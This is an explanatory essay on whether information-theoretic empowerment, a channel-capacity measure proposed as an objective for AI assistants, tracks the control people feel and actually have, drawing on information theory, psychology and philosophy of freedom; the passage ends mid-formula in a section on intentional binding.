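# Does information-theoretic empowerment measure the control people feel and have?

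## What does empowerment measure, and why compare it with people's control?

In information theory and artificial intelligence, empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. An agent is anything that acts and senses, such as a bacterium, a robot, or a person at a keyboard. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* while looking for a rule that could guide an organism with no particular task. They observed that chimpanzees strive for status, people for money, and players of the board game Othello for positions with many legal moves. Having these things lets them do more later, and empowerment is an attempt to quantify that ability.

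The word "empowerment" was already used outside mathematics to mean people gaining power over their own affairs. In the technical sense, it is a quantity that anyone with a good model of the situation can compute without knowing what the agent wants. This has attracted researchers who build AI assistants, and several of them propose that an assistant should raise the empowerment of the person it serves. The proposal makes sense only if higher empowerment goes with more control for that person. It may not, because empowerment is computed from a table of probabilities that doesn't include what the person feels or is trying to do.

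### Actions, observations and bits

A person presses one of two buttons, Open or Close, to control a window, then looks at the result. The button press is the action, A, and what the person sees is the observation, S (for the agent's sensor). The motor, the wiring and the weather can all affect the result, and the formalism combines their effects in one table, p(s | a), which gives the probability of each observation for each button. In his theory of communication, Claude Shannon used the same kind of table to describe a noisy line between a sender and a receiver, and called it a channel. Here the same person is both sender and receiver, sending a signal by pressing a button and receiving it by looking at the window.

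Entropy measures how uncertain the observation is before anyone looks:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms; one bit is 0.693 nats. If the buttons work and the person presses each equally often, open and closed are equally likely and the entropy is 1 bit. If the person only presses Open, the outcome is certain and the entropy is 0.

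Some of that uncertainty may have nothing to do with the buttons. The conditional entropy, H(S | A), is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows which button the person pressed. Subtracting it gives the mutual information between action and observation:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

For the working window, the second term is 0, so the mutual information is the full bit, or 0.69 nats. Now suppose the wind determines the outcome, so that the window is open half the time whichever button the person presses. The outcome still has one bit of entropy, but knowing which button was pressed removes none of it, so the mutual information is 0. It is also 0 if the window has jammed shut, and whenever both buttons have the same distribution of outcomes. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this quantity as a measure of both how controllable and how varied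 the outcomes are.

Most real controls fall between the working window and the jammed one. Suppose the Close button fails one time in ten and leaves the window open, just as Open does. If both buttons are used equally often, the window ends up closed after 45% of presses, and H(S) is 0.6881 nats. Half the presses are on Close, and each leaves 0.3251 nats of uncertainty, so H(S | A) is 0.1625 nats. The mutual information is the difference, 0.526 nats.

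That figure depends on how often the person presses each button, which seems an odd thing for a measure of the window to depend on. Channel capacity removes the dependence by taking the mix of actions that makes the mutual information largest:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

For the faulty window, the best mix uses Open, the reliable button, for about 54% of presses and carries 0.529 nats, which is barely more than equal use carries. The gain can be much larger. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. Using all 100 equally carries little more than 0.05 nats, because the last action is rarely chosen. The best mix gives that action half the weight, so the capacity is 0.69 nats, the same as for two reliable buttons.

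### One step and n steps

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to its own later observations. For a single action at time t, with the observation one step later, it is

E = max over p(aₜ) of I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊₁)

For n-step empowerment, a whole sequence of n actions takes the place of the single one, and the observation is the one that follows the last of them:

Eₙ = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ)

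When no chance is involved, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. In Klyubin and colleagues' first worked example, an agent on an endless grid can step in four directions or stand still, and it senses its own position. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. There are 3,125 five-step sequences, but most end in the same cell as others, so the five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. With noise, counting outcomes no longer works, so researchers use the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It usually starts by weighting all actions equally, then shifts weight towards those whose outcomes stand out from the average, until the empowerment estimate stops rising. The computation grows quickly because each further step multiplies the number of sequences.

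Empowerment concerns what an agent could do, which matters for any comparison with human control. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest imagining the agent with its controller removed and studying the empty shell that remains. The maximising mix of actions is used to calculate empowerment, not to predict behaviour. In the window example, that mix includes pressing Open at random 54% of the time, although nobody operates a window that way.

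The table must also describe causes. Suppose a window opens by itself in sunshine, and its owner likes to press a dead Open button on sunny days. A log of presses and outcomes would show substantial mutual information between them, even though the button has no effect. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, therefore define the channel by intervention, so that p(s | a) gives the probabilities of outcomes when someone sets the action independently of everything else. A researcher who estimates scores from ordinary usage data first has to rule out common causes like the sunshine.

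### What people could do and what they tend to do

Capacity is hard to estimate for a real person, since nobody sees them try every sequence of actions. Partly for this reason, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), a paper on training assistants, uses a different quantity. It takes the mutual information between the human's current action and the state at a random later moment, with near moments more likely than distant ones, given how the human and the assistant actually behave. The overall objective sums these amounts over time, giving later ones less weight. The paper calls this "effective empowerment". "Policy-based empowerment" is a safer name (a policy is a rule or habit for choosing actions), because "effective control" means something different. Other authors use "actualized" or "on-policy" empowerment for much the same idea, and call the capacity "potential"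 empowerment.

The window shows how much the two can differ. The table compares the capacity with the information, in nats, that each of three habits of use carries.

| Window | Open and Close equally often | Open nine times in ten | Always Open | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both buttons work | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Close fails one time in ten | 0.526 | 0.270 | 0 | 0.529 |
| Both buttons have the same outcomes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

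Someone who likes fresh air and always presses Open gets what they want every time, but their policy-based empowerment is 0, the same as for someone whose window is stuck. The capacity does distinguish the two people.

The influence a person realises through a habit cannot exceed the capacity, because the capacity is the maximum over all possible habits. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove this for the general case in which a person reacts to events as they unfold. They also warn against reading the shortfall as a failing in the person. Someone who picks one of N goals and goes straight for it needs at most log₂ N bits of the channel, however large its capacity. Using the full capacity would usually require acting partly at random, which is close to the opposite of pursuing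 a goal. They conclude that none of the quantities they compare, including capacity and realised influence, is the amount of control a person has exerted.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker on a mountain to illustrate the difference between "being in control" and actively exerting it. The hiker is in control when standing on the peak, with trails leading down on every side, and exerts control by walking down one trail today and another tomorrow. Capacity is high at the peak even if the hiker never moves, but policy-based empowerment is high only if the hiker's choice of trail varies and the trails lead to different places.

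### Four choices behind every score

An empowerment score is any number someone has computed or estimated as a person's empowerment in a given situation. The same situation can have different scores, because the definition leaves four things open and each can change the result.

The score depends most obviously on the set of actions. Adding a third button that opens the window halfway raises the score from 1 bit to 1.58, provided the person can tell half open from open. Adding a second Open button doesn't change it. The score also depends on what counts as an action, and researchers disagree about whether that is a single move, a sequence fixed in advance, or a strategy that responds to what happens along the way. For the same sensor readings, a strategy with feedback can never score lower than a fixed sequence, because a fixed sequence is a strategy that ignores the readings.

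The score also depends on what the agent observes. Klyubin and colleagues added a pushable box to their grid. If the sensor reports the positions of both the agent and the box, the five-step score is 5.93 bits far from the box and as much as 7.79 bits close to it, because there the agent can bring about more combinations of the two positions. If the sensor leaves out the box, the score is 5.93 bits everywhere. Whether standing near the box counts as an advantage therefore depends on which variables the sensor reports, even though the world is the same in both cases.

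Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents in the survival game Crafter and computed empowerment over the agent's inventory alone. Had they included health and hunger, an agent could have earned credit for precise control over those values, for example through a skill that lowers its own health. The restriction is reasonable, but it reflects the researchers' judgement about which things are worth controlling. Empowerment can be computed without knowing an agent's goals, but researchers may still introduce goals through their choice of variables.

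Changing the horizon, the number of steps before the observation, can reverse a ranking. Jung and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, and express each score as an effective number of outcomes (the exponential of the score in nats). State 3 is a dead end with a single outcome. From state 2 the two actions lead to entirely separate outcomes, and from state 1 the outcomes partly overlap.

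| Steps | Outcomes from state 1 | Outcomes from state 2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 2 | State 2 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 2 | State 1 |
| 5 | 2.02 | 2 | State 1, barely |

An assistant would steer its user to state 2 if it looked one step ahead, but to state 1 if it looked two steps ahead, even with correct calculations in both cases. In *AvE* (2020), an early proposal for assistance through empowerment, the designer chooses the horizon, which is the number of steps the assistant looks ahead.

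The last choice is the model of the dynamics, or whose table of probabilities goes into the formula. Suppose the window's two buttons swap functions at random every night. A technician who knows today's wiring has a table in which each button has one certain outcome, and computes 1 bit. The occupant doesn't know the wiring and can only average over the two possibilities, so in the occupant's table each button opens the window half the time, and empowerment is 0. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives a similar example, in which an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it is, and none if it has no idea.

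People can also be wrong, not just uncertain. An occupant who believes that the Close button is broken and that the window stays open whichever button they press would calculate a score of 0 for a window that works perfectly. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own approximation of it, which a poor model of the world can skew. When the person has an AI assistant, the true table also includes the assistant's habits, so if the assistant behaves differently, the person's score changes even though everything else stays the same.

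The claim "empowerment tracks control" is therefore not yet precise enough to test. It could hold over a five-second horizon but not over a day, or when empowerment is computed from the user's beliefs but not from the true dynamics. Researchers need to report all four choices, and ideally make them before seeing how people respond.

### Why anyone wants the number to track control

The usual way to build a helpful assistant is to have it infer what the user wants and help achieve it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that this is difficult because people pursue their goals clumsily, may not know what their goals are, and change their minds. An assistant that guesses even slightly wrong can do real harm. An assistant based on empowerment doesn't have to guess the person's goal. It only needs to make sure the person's actions can still affect what happens, for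 instance by moving an obstacle out of the way, and can let the person choose where to go. The paper compares this to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions without prescribing the outcome. Researchers have since trained such assistants and tested some of them with people.

Empowerment also appeals to people who don't work on assistants. *Empowerment as a metric for Optimization in HCI* (Trendafilov, Murray-Smith and Polani, 2015) proposes it as an objective measure of how much control a user has over an interface, a single number that accounts for delay, noise and error. Designers could calculate it before paying for user studies. Others worry that people will gradually lose control to automated systems, and would like a quantity to monitor.

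Even researchers who share these aims have doubts. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, agree that an assistant should not have to know its users' actual goals. But they object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they regard as a key part of power. It also makes no allowance for bounded rationality, the ordinary limits on how well people plan and choose, because the formula maximises over every possible mix of actions, including sequences that no human would ever find.

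### Score, feeling and effect

People often confuse three things when they argue about empowerment. The empowerment score is a calculated number. Felt control is how much control a person experiences or reports having. Effective control is how much a person's choices affect what happens and can steer it toward their goals, whether or not they feel that control.

The original paper informally introduces empowerment as the "perceived" amount of influence an agent has, which is easy to confuse with a feeling of control. "Perceived" there means only that the effect shows up in the agent's sensors, so even a thermostat can perceive in this sense. A person whose eyes register every consequence of every action may still not feel in control.

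Empowerment, effective control and felt control can differ, as the window with the nightly rewiring shows. Calculated from the true wiring, its empowerment is one bit. To measure effective control, one can use an assigned-goal test: draw a goal at random, open or closed with equal chances, ask the occupant to reach it with one press, and record the share of goals reached. The occupant will succeed half the time, no better than with a jammed window. Neither calculation determines how much control the occupant feels. Some people might find the window maddening, while others might feel fully in charge of it after a run of lucky presses.

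In the simpler cases, the score and the test rank the three windows in the same order. The occupant reaches every goal with two working buttons, 95% of goals when the Close button fails one time in ten, and 50% when both buttons have the same outcomes. The corresponding scores are 0.693, 0.529 and 0 nats. The sizes of the differences don't match, since the faulty button lowers the score by nearly a quarter but the share of goals reached by only a twentieth.

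### Checking a measure against a criterion

Researchers validate a measure by checking it against a criterion, an independent measure of the thing it stands for. Universities, for example, compare applicants' entrance test scores with the grades the same students later earn. The test is valid for that purpose to the extent that it predicts the grades. Empowerment has two obvious criteria, people's reports of felt control and a test of effective control, and the score could predict one well and the other badly. Trendafilov and colleagues in effect claim that it could predict both, since they suggest that models of empowerment could predict users' performance and users' perception of their own performance.

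Control must be measured independently of empowerment, and this condition is the easiest to violate. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes. If a researcher then counts every outcome as a possible goal and calculates how many goals are reachable, the two figures must agree, so their agreement is no evidence about people. A test needs data that could have turned out differently, such as what people say about a situation or how often they succeed in it.

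The choice of situations matters almost as much. Practically any measure of control will score a working window above a jammed one. A demanding test includes cases where the score and the criterion could disagree, like the rewired buttons, and compares situations that differ in control but are equally pleasant and easy.

How closely empowerment must agree with people's control depends on how it is used. A loose correlation across ordinary devices is enough for a designer who wants a rough idea of which of two joysticks will frustrate people. An assistant that maximises empowerment needs closer agreement, because it steers towards the situations that score highest, and those may be unlike any in which someone has checked the measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that such an assistant can choose to give a person broad influence over things that serve none of the person's goals.

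Researchers can measure felt control by asking people about it, although self-reports have their problems. Effective control is harder to measure because people can't directly report it, and researchers must first decide which goals count, how capable the person must be, and whether to include successes that came about by luck.

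## What would count as the control a person really has?

Psychologists use "control" to mean many things. Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, used two distinctions to sort more than 100 terms. The first is roughly between the control people have (objective control), the control they believe they have (subjective control), and the episodes in which they act and see what happens (experiences of control). The second is between agents, means and ends. For example, a switch gives someone control over a lamp only if the person can reach the switch and the switch works. The encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* similarly separates the belief that an outcome is controllable from the belief that one has the skill to control it.

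Effective control is objective, and a researcher could plausibly define it in four ways: by the contingencies an experimenter programmed, by people's success in a test with assigned goals, by their success with their own goals, or by counterfactual dependence, meaning that the outcome would have been different if the person had chosen differently. All four have flaws, and programmed contingencies can't test the concept of empowerment at all.

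### What the experimenter programmed

In a laboratory, the programmed contingencies look like the obvious standard, since the experimenter wrote them and knows them exactly. A contingency is the difference an action makes to the probability of an outcome. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the usual formula:

ΔP = p(r | a) − p(r | not a)

Here a is the action and r is the outcome, usually a reward. If a light comes on 75% of the time after a button press and 25% of the time without one, ΔP is 0.5. Psychologists have long checked people's judgements of control against ΔP. *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios* (Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock, 2023) describes a 1979 experiment in which Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave participants 0, 25, 50 or 75% control over a light, as measured by ΔP, and asked how much control they had. This tested the participants' judgement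 because they had to work out the answer from what they saw and could get it wrong.

Comparing empowerment with ΔP is not a test of that kind. Both are calculated from p(s | a), the table that the experimenter programmed, so no fact about people could make the comparison fail.

Liljeholm's own proposal shows how close the two sides can be. Instrumental divergence is a measure of how much the outcome distributions of the available actions differ, and Liljeholm suggests it as an index of agency. For two actions with outcome distributions T₁ and T₂, whose average is T*, it is

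ID = ½ Σ T₁(o) log [T₁(o) / T*(o)] + ½ Σ T₂(o) log [T₂(o) / T*(o)]

This equals the mutual information between action and outcome when a person uses both actions equally often. For the window with the faulty Close button, it is 0.526 nats, barely below the empowerment of 0.529. Across a hundred two-button devices, the two measures would correlate almost perfectly because of how their formulas are defined.

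Formulas that start from the same table can also give conflicting results. Suppose that pressing a button raises the chance of a light from 25% to 75% on one device, and from 0% to 50% on another. ΔP is 0.5 for both. Empowerment is 0.19 bits for the first device and 0.32 bits for the second, where the light never comes on unless the button is pressed. The table can't settle which device gives a person more control, because both formulas describe the table correctly.

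Programmed contingencies are still useful for checking estimates. Researchers often estimate empowerment from records of behaviour, and they can test a method for errors on a device whose exact empowerment they know. The 25–75% device has an empowerment of 0.19 bits, so a method that returns 0.5 bits is faulty. Returning 0.19 bits shows that the method estimated the device's empowerment correctly, but not whether empowerment should be called control.

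### Success with assigned goals and with one's own

The assigned-goal test avoids this circularity if real people take it. They must find the right button, understand what it does and press it in time, so they may fail even on a device with a high score. In Skinner's terms, programmed contingencies cover only the link from means to ends, while the test also covers the link from the agent to the means.

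A drawback of this test is that a researcher has to choose the goals. A keyboard, for example, gives people excellent control if the goals are sentences but very little if they are melodies. The test also needs a baseline, since even someone with a jammed window "reaches" half the goals by chance.

Counting how often people achieve their own goals, though it may seem a more natural way to measure control, would miss whether they could still get what they want if their wants changed. Liljeholm gives an example with two environments. In one, the first of two actions usually brings food and never water, and the second usually brings water and never food. In the other, both actions usually bring food and never water. The two environments have the same expected value for someone equally hungry and thirsty. But after a large meal without a drink, that person badly wants water, and only the first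 environment offers a way to get it. Liljeholm uses the example to criticize the psychological theory that values actions by the rewards they currently bring, but it counts equally against judging control by how well people's current wishes are met.

Following people for longer would help, since the resident of the second environment would soon complain of thirst, but it would not help with people whose wishes never change. In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987) discusses a version of this problem built into consumer theory. Economists usually value a set of affordable goods by the best item in it. If everything else in the set disappears, the consumer still buys the same thing and, by the standard account, has lost nothing. Sen objects that the consumer still has less freedom. For example, someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who starves, but only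 the person fasting could have chosen to eat.

Sen also separates how much freedom a person has from how much it contributes to their well-being. This matters for a criterion of control because a shopper's indifference to the goods that disappeared is a reason to think the loss unimportant, but it isn't evidence that the shopper has as many options as before.

### Whether the outcome would have been different

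Counterfactual dependence captures what the fasting person has and the starving person lacks. In psychology, James Nickels and colleagues proposed in 1992 to define control as making a difference to outcomes. Cramer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a child who may choose one of an adult's two closed hands. If one hand holds a candy and the other is empty, the child has control, because a different choice would have had a different result. If both hands hold a candy, or neither does, the child has no control. They measure control as the share of pairs of options that lead to different outcomes. Two options with different outcomes give 100%. If there are three options and exactly two share an outcome, the result is 67%, because two of the three possible pairs differ.

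What happens depends entirely on the child's choice, but the child doesn't know which hand to pick, so choosing gives no better chance of getting the candy than flipping a coin.

Cramer and colleagues put 496 students in much the same position. Each student chose from two to five options marked A or B, believing that one letter stood for two minutes of a boring task and the other for twenty, but not knowing which. With one A and one B, the choice determined how long the task would be, and the students rated their control at about 26% on average. With two As, the choice had no effect, and the average rating was 3% if they were asked before choosing and 13% if asked afterwards. With three or more options, ratings didn't reliably depend on whether the letters differed. This is weak evidence because the students answered only one question about control. It does suggest that people think they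 have some control when an outcome merely depends on their choice, but much less than the 100% the definition implies.

An outcome can also depend on a choice that someone else makes. *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction* (Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen, 2002) describes an experiment in which either the participant or the experimenter picked an envelope, and the envelopes contained either different working times or identical ones. When the experimenter picked and the times differed, the participant's working time depended on the experimenter's choice.

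Sen thought a person can have control through somebody else's choices. Begon (2015) reports in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* that Sen considered it hard or even impossible to give each person "all the levers of control over her own life". Sen therefore distinguished between operating the levers oneself and getting what one would have chosen. In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) recounts Sen's example of an unconscious patient who is known to object to a certain treatment. The doctors withhold it, although they believe this lowers the chance of recovery. The patient's wishes determine what happens even though the patient does nothing.

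The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Sen was counting luck as freedom, since people's wishes sometimes come true for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Pettit responds by requiring that a person get the result because they prefer it, and that the preference be decisive whatever it is, so that someone who would get A by preferring A would also get B by preferring B. He adds that this must not depend on anyone's favour. An oil-rich ruler who pays for excellent schools and hospitals on a whim, and lets people use them or not as they please, has improved his subjects' prospects, but they still depend on his favour.

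Begon argues against Sen using the case of a disabled person who can go out whenever she wants. Sen counts her as equally capable whether volunteers always help her or servants have to obey her. Begon disagrees because the volunteers' goodwill may run out. Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, argues that the approaches of Sen and Pettit are closer than their exchange suggests. But the difference still matters in practice for a researcher, because any test of where the woman can go today would give the same result in both cases.

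An outcome may depend on what a person does or on what the person wants. Defining control as dependence on actions brings the circularity back, because the table p(s | a) records exactly that dependence and leaves out any dependence on wants. Researchers can't directly change people's preferences, but the assigned-goal test is a practical substitute, in which they vary the goal and check whether the outcome changes to match.

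### Counting options

Economists have addressed some of this question in trying to measure freedom of choice. They start from an opportunity set, the list of options a person can choose from, and ask when one list offers more freedom than another. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, introduced three assumptions that seem hard to reject. All lists with a single option offer the same freedom, since none allows a choice. A list of two options offers more freedom than a list with only one of them. Adding the same new option to two lists doesn't change which offers more freedom.

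Together these assumptions allow only one ranking, which is by the number of options. A list with only tea ranks equal to a list with only coffee, and adding juice to both keeps them equal. Repeating such swaps shows that any two lists of the same length are equal. Tea and coffee together rank above tea alone, and they still do after the same options are added to both lists, so a longer list always ranks higher.

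When chance plays no part, empowerment also ranks situations by counting outcomes, so economists' objections to counting apply to it too. By counting, a menu of five soups that a diner dislikes offers more freedom than a menu of two dishes the diner loves. Many economists concluded that a measure of freedom needs information about preferences. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* surveys the alternatives, including valuing a menu by its best option and considering several preferences that a person might come to have.

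If a list is worth only as much as its best option, then Sen's consumer is again no worse off after losing everything else in the shop. Another approach is to rank lists by freedom and use the person's preferences to supplement that ranking. Nicolas Gravel's *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* shows that the combined ranking is transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) only if the person's preferences already agree with the freedom ranking wherever it can compare two lists. Otherwise, only a weaker kind of consistency is possible.

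### Four cases

The candidates are easiest to compare in situations that drive them apart.

Suppose a servant opens or closes a window according to what the occupant wants, before the occupant has moved, and overrides the window's buttons if they conflict with that wish. If an experimenter has the occupant press the buttons at random, the window still follows the wish, so the presses carry no information about the outcome and the occupant's empowerment is 0. Yet the occupant gets every wish, and would also do perfectly in an assigned-goal test if they sincerely adopted the assigned goals. The score of 0 is correct for the control the buttons give, but a measure of getting what one would choose should give this occupant the highest score. Pettit would also ask whether the servant is free to stop granting the wishes.

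A woman sits in a room whose door she wrongly believes is locked. Turning the handle would let her out, so the programmed contingencies are those of an ordinary room, and she has one bit of empowerment for staying or leaving. But because of her false belief, she will fail to leave even if she wants to. Begon's account of free choice includes knowing the relevant facts, and Liljeholm cites the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby for the related view that agency requires knowing how to bring things about. On either view, the woman lacks knowledge she needs, even though the handle works. An assigned-goal test would be awkward because asking her to leave suggests that leaving is possible, which might prompt her to try the handle for the first time.

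In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke imagined a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a locked room with someone he longs to see. He wakes up delighted and has no wish to go. Locke concluded that the man stays willingly but is not free to leave. The man has what he wants, but nothing he could do or want would change where he is. If a test assigned him the goal of staying or leaving with equal probability, he would succeed half the time, the same as with a jammed window.

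In a variant from Sen's *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Kim plans to spend Sunday at home, and thugs then order him not to go out, threatening severe punishment. Sen argues that Kim has lost some opportunity even though he does what he had planned, because he can no longer choose freely to stay. The threat exposes a weakness in empowerment that the lock does not. Kim's two actions led to a day at home or a walk before the thugs came, and now lead to a day at home or a beating. Empowerment is 1 bit in both situations because each has two distinguishable outcomes.

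A person's success rate with their own goals can rise because they stop wanting what they can't get. Suppose a man can reach two of the ten towns in his region by bus. He used to want to see all ten, but over the years he has stopped thinking about the other eight. His success rate has gone from 20% to 100%, though the buses haven't changed. Sen describes a disabled person whose resigned contentment hides the fact that he can't move about freely. Pettit argues that if getting what one wanted were enough for freedom, a prisoner could become free by learning to want prison. An assigned-goal test still gives 20% if the researcher draws goals from all ten towns. But if the researcher draws them from the towns people say they would like to visit, the test has the same defect as counting people's successes with their own goals. The danger is greater when the system under study can influence what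 its users want.

| Case | Programmed contingencies | Assigned-goal test | Own goals | Counterfactual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servant grants each wish unasked | No control | Full control | Full control | None on actions, full on wishes |
| Door is unlocked, but she doesn't know | Full control | Little, unless the request makes her try the door | Little, if she wants to leave | Full on actions, little on wishes |
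| Locked room, where he is glad to stay | No control | Chance level | Full control | None on actions or wishes |
| Wishes lowered to fit the options | Limited, as before | Limited, as before, if the list of goals is fixed | Rises from limited to full | Limited, as before |

Success with one's own goals is the worst measure, because by that measure the man in the locked room and the man who forgot about eight towns both have full control. The assigned-goal test comes closest to what most people would say about these cases, as long as the researcher fixes the list of goals in advance and compares the result with chance. The test doesn't distinguish a servant who must obey from one who obeys only because he wants to. Repeating it after giving the servant a reason to refuse would at least show how much of the occupant's success depends on the servant's goodwill.

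### Is there a single right answer?

One response to the table is that "control" may cover several different things, in which case none of the four candidates is right or wrong. The servant's master may have one kind of control and lack another. Psychologists and philosophers who studied control for other reasons often ended up listing several kinds. Averill (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, looks back on a review that separated behavioural control (acting on the environment), cognitive control (reducing uncertainty and giving events a meaning) and decisional control (having a choice between courses of action). Averill found that each kind sometimes increases stress, sometimes reduces it and sometimes has no effect, so we can't identify the real kind by its benefits. Sen likewise divides freedom into an opportunity aspect, concerned with what people can achieve, and a process aspect,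 concerned with whether they decide for themselves. Gravel's result makes it less likely that some weighting will combine such things into one scale.

This view is probably correct about the word "control". Even effective control requires both that the outcome depend on a person's choice and that the person be able to steer it. When the child chooses between two hands, the outcome depends on the choice, but the child can't steer it.

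An empowerment score can still be refuted. Suppose people in one situation reach fewer assigned goals than people in another, satisfy fewer of their own wishes, and see outcomes that depend less on what they want. If the first situation has the higher score, then the score has ranked the two wrongly on effective control, whichever of these criteria one prefers, so nobody has to decide how to weight them. Programmed contingencies and the dependence of outcomes on actions can't be used in this comparison, because both come from the same table as the score.

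Foster's *Notes on Effective Freedom* uses similar reasoning to compare opportunity sets. One set offers more "effective freedom" than another only if, for every preference ordering under consideration, it contains an option better than everything in the other set. This is freedom to choose well under changing tastes, which is narrower than effective control. The method can rank sets even when the preference orderings differ sharply. But it leaves many pairs unranked, and a researcher who requires several criteria of control to agree will have the same problem. The servant's room and an ordinary room with working buttons may have to stay unranked. Agreement can also mislead if all the criteria ignore the same fact, such as whether the servant can quit.

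It is nevertheless easy to construct cases that clearly disagree with the score. One panel might have sixteen unlabelled buttons, each of which turns a lamp a different colour, and another might have two buttons labelled "red" and "blue". Calculated from the wiring, the first panel has 4 bits of empowerment and the second has 1. Newcomers who get one press to produce red or blue succeed about 6% of the time with the unlabelled panel and every time with the labelled one. Even if the researcher draws goals from all sixteen colours, they succeed 12.5% of the time with the labelled panel and about 6% with the unlabelled one. If most users happen to want red or blue, they also satisfy more of their own wishes with the labelled panel, and the lamp's colour depends on what they want only with that panel. A defender of empowerment could recalculate the scores from what newcomers know, which gives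 0 bits for the unlabelled panel and 1 bit for the labelled one. That puts the panels in the right order, but the wiring diagram is then no longer enough to calculate how much control a user has.

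## How is felt control measured, and how reliable are the measures?

Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, or infer it from people's judgements of something else, usually the time between an action and its effect. Most of this work concerns the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an action and, through it, an event. This is narrower than felt control. A driver stuck in traffic knows that they are steering the car but may not feel in control of the journey.

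### Asking people

The simplest way to measure felt control is to ask one question after each trial. In *Am I in control?*, Giersiepen, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings from 48 people who used two keys to steer a spaceship along a winding path. After each run of about five seconds, participants rated how much control they felt over the steering, from 1 (none) to 7 (full). The researchers added random noise to the steering, weak in some blocks and strong in others. Ratings were lower when the noise was strong and when the ship strayed further from the path, as we would expect if they track felt control.

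After each run, participants saw a gain of 4 cents, a loss of 2 cents or a neutral grey circle. The researchers told them that the outcome depended on how accurately they had steered, but it did not. Ratings rose after a gain and fell after a loss, though the noise had a larger effect. So even when people are asked specifically about steering, their answers partly reflect how well they think they did.

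What a rating measures also depends on how the question is worded. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, asked participants how much control they thought they had over "behavioral outcomes". Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, asked how confident they were that their key presses had produced the tones they heard. Someone can be certain they caused a tone without having had any control over which tone it was. A researcher who wants to compare ratings with an empowerment score therefore needs to ask how much the choice of action affected the outcome, not just whether the action caused it.

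The Sense of Agency Scale measures people's general beliefs about their agency rather than their feeling of control over a particular event. Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *The Sense of Agency Scale*, had 236 students rate their agreement with 36 statements from 1 to 7, then selected 13 for analysis. Two dimensions fitted the answers better than the single one they had expected. "Positive agency" includes statements like "I am in full control of what I do", and "negative agency" includes "My actions just happen without my intention". The two correlated at only −0.39, so many people who agree with the first kind of statement don't firmly reject the second. Xu, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring general sense of agency*, found the same two dimensions in a survey of 8,237 people in Japan.

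A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences rather than random error. Tapal and colleagues estimated it at 0.75 to 0.80 for the two parts of the scale. When 91 of the students answered again two months later, the correlations between the two occasions were 0.78 and 0.74. These correlations are for the underlying dimensions, with measurement error removed, so the raw scores were probably somewhat less stable.

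This stability makes the scale unsuitable for comparing devices, since a person's score should be the same whichever joystick they have just used. The scale could still help researchers adjust for people who feel in control of everything. In the spaceship experiment, differences between participants accounted for about 17% of the variation in ratings, which is a good reason to have each person rate every situation.

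### Timing an action and its effect

People tend to underestimate the interval between a voluntary action and its effect. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported this in 2002 and called it intentional binding. Many researchers have since used it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. Participants aren't asked about control, so they are less likely to guess the experiment's purpose and adjust their answers.

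Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, measured binding for a keypad button, a laptop touchpad and a sensor that detected taps on the participant's own forearm. In each trial, the participant uses a foot switch to start a clock with a single hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds. They watch the hand go round at least once, then tap when they like. A buzzer sounds 250 milliseconds (ms) later. The hand keeps moving for another second or two, then disappears. The participant reports where it was pointing when they tapped or, in other blocks, when the buzzer sounded.

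People misread a moving clock even when an action has no effect, so the experiment also needs baseline trials, some with a tap and no buzzer and some with a buzzer and no tap. If each error is the judged time minus the actual time, then

binding = (error for tap with buzzer − error for tap alone) + (error for buzzer alone − error for buzzer after tap)

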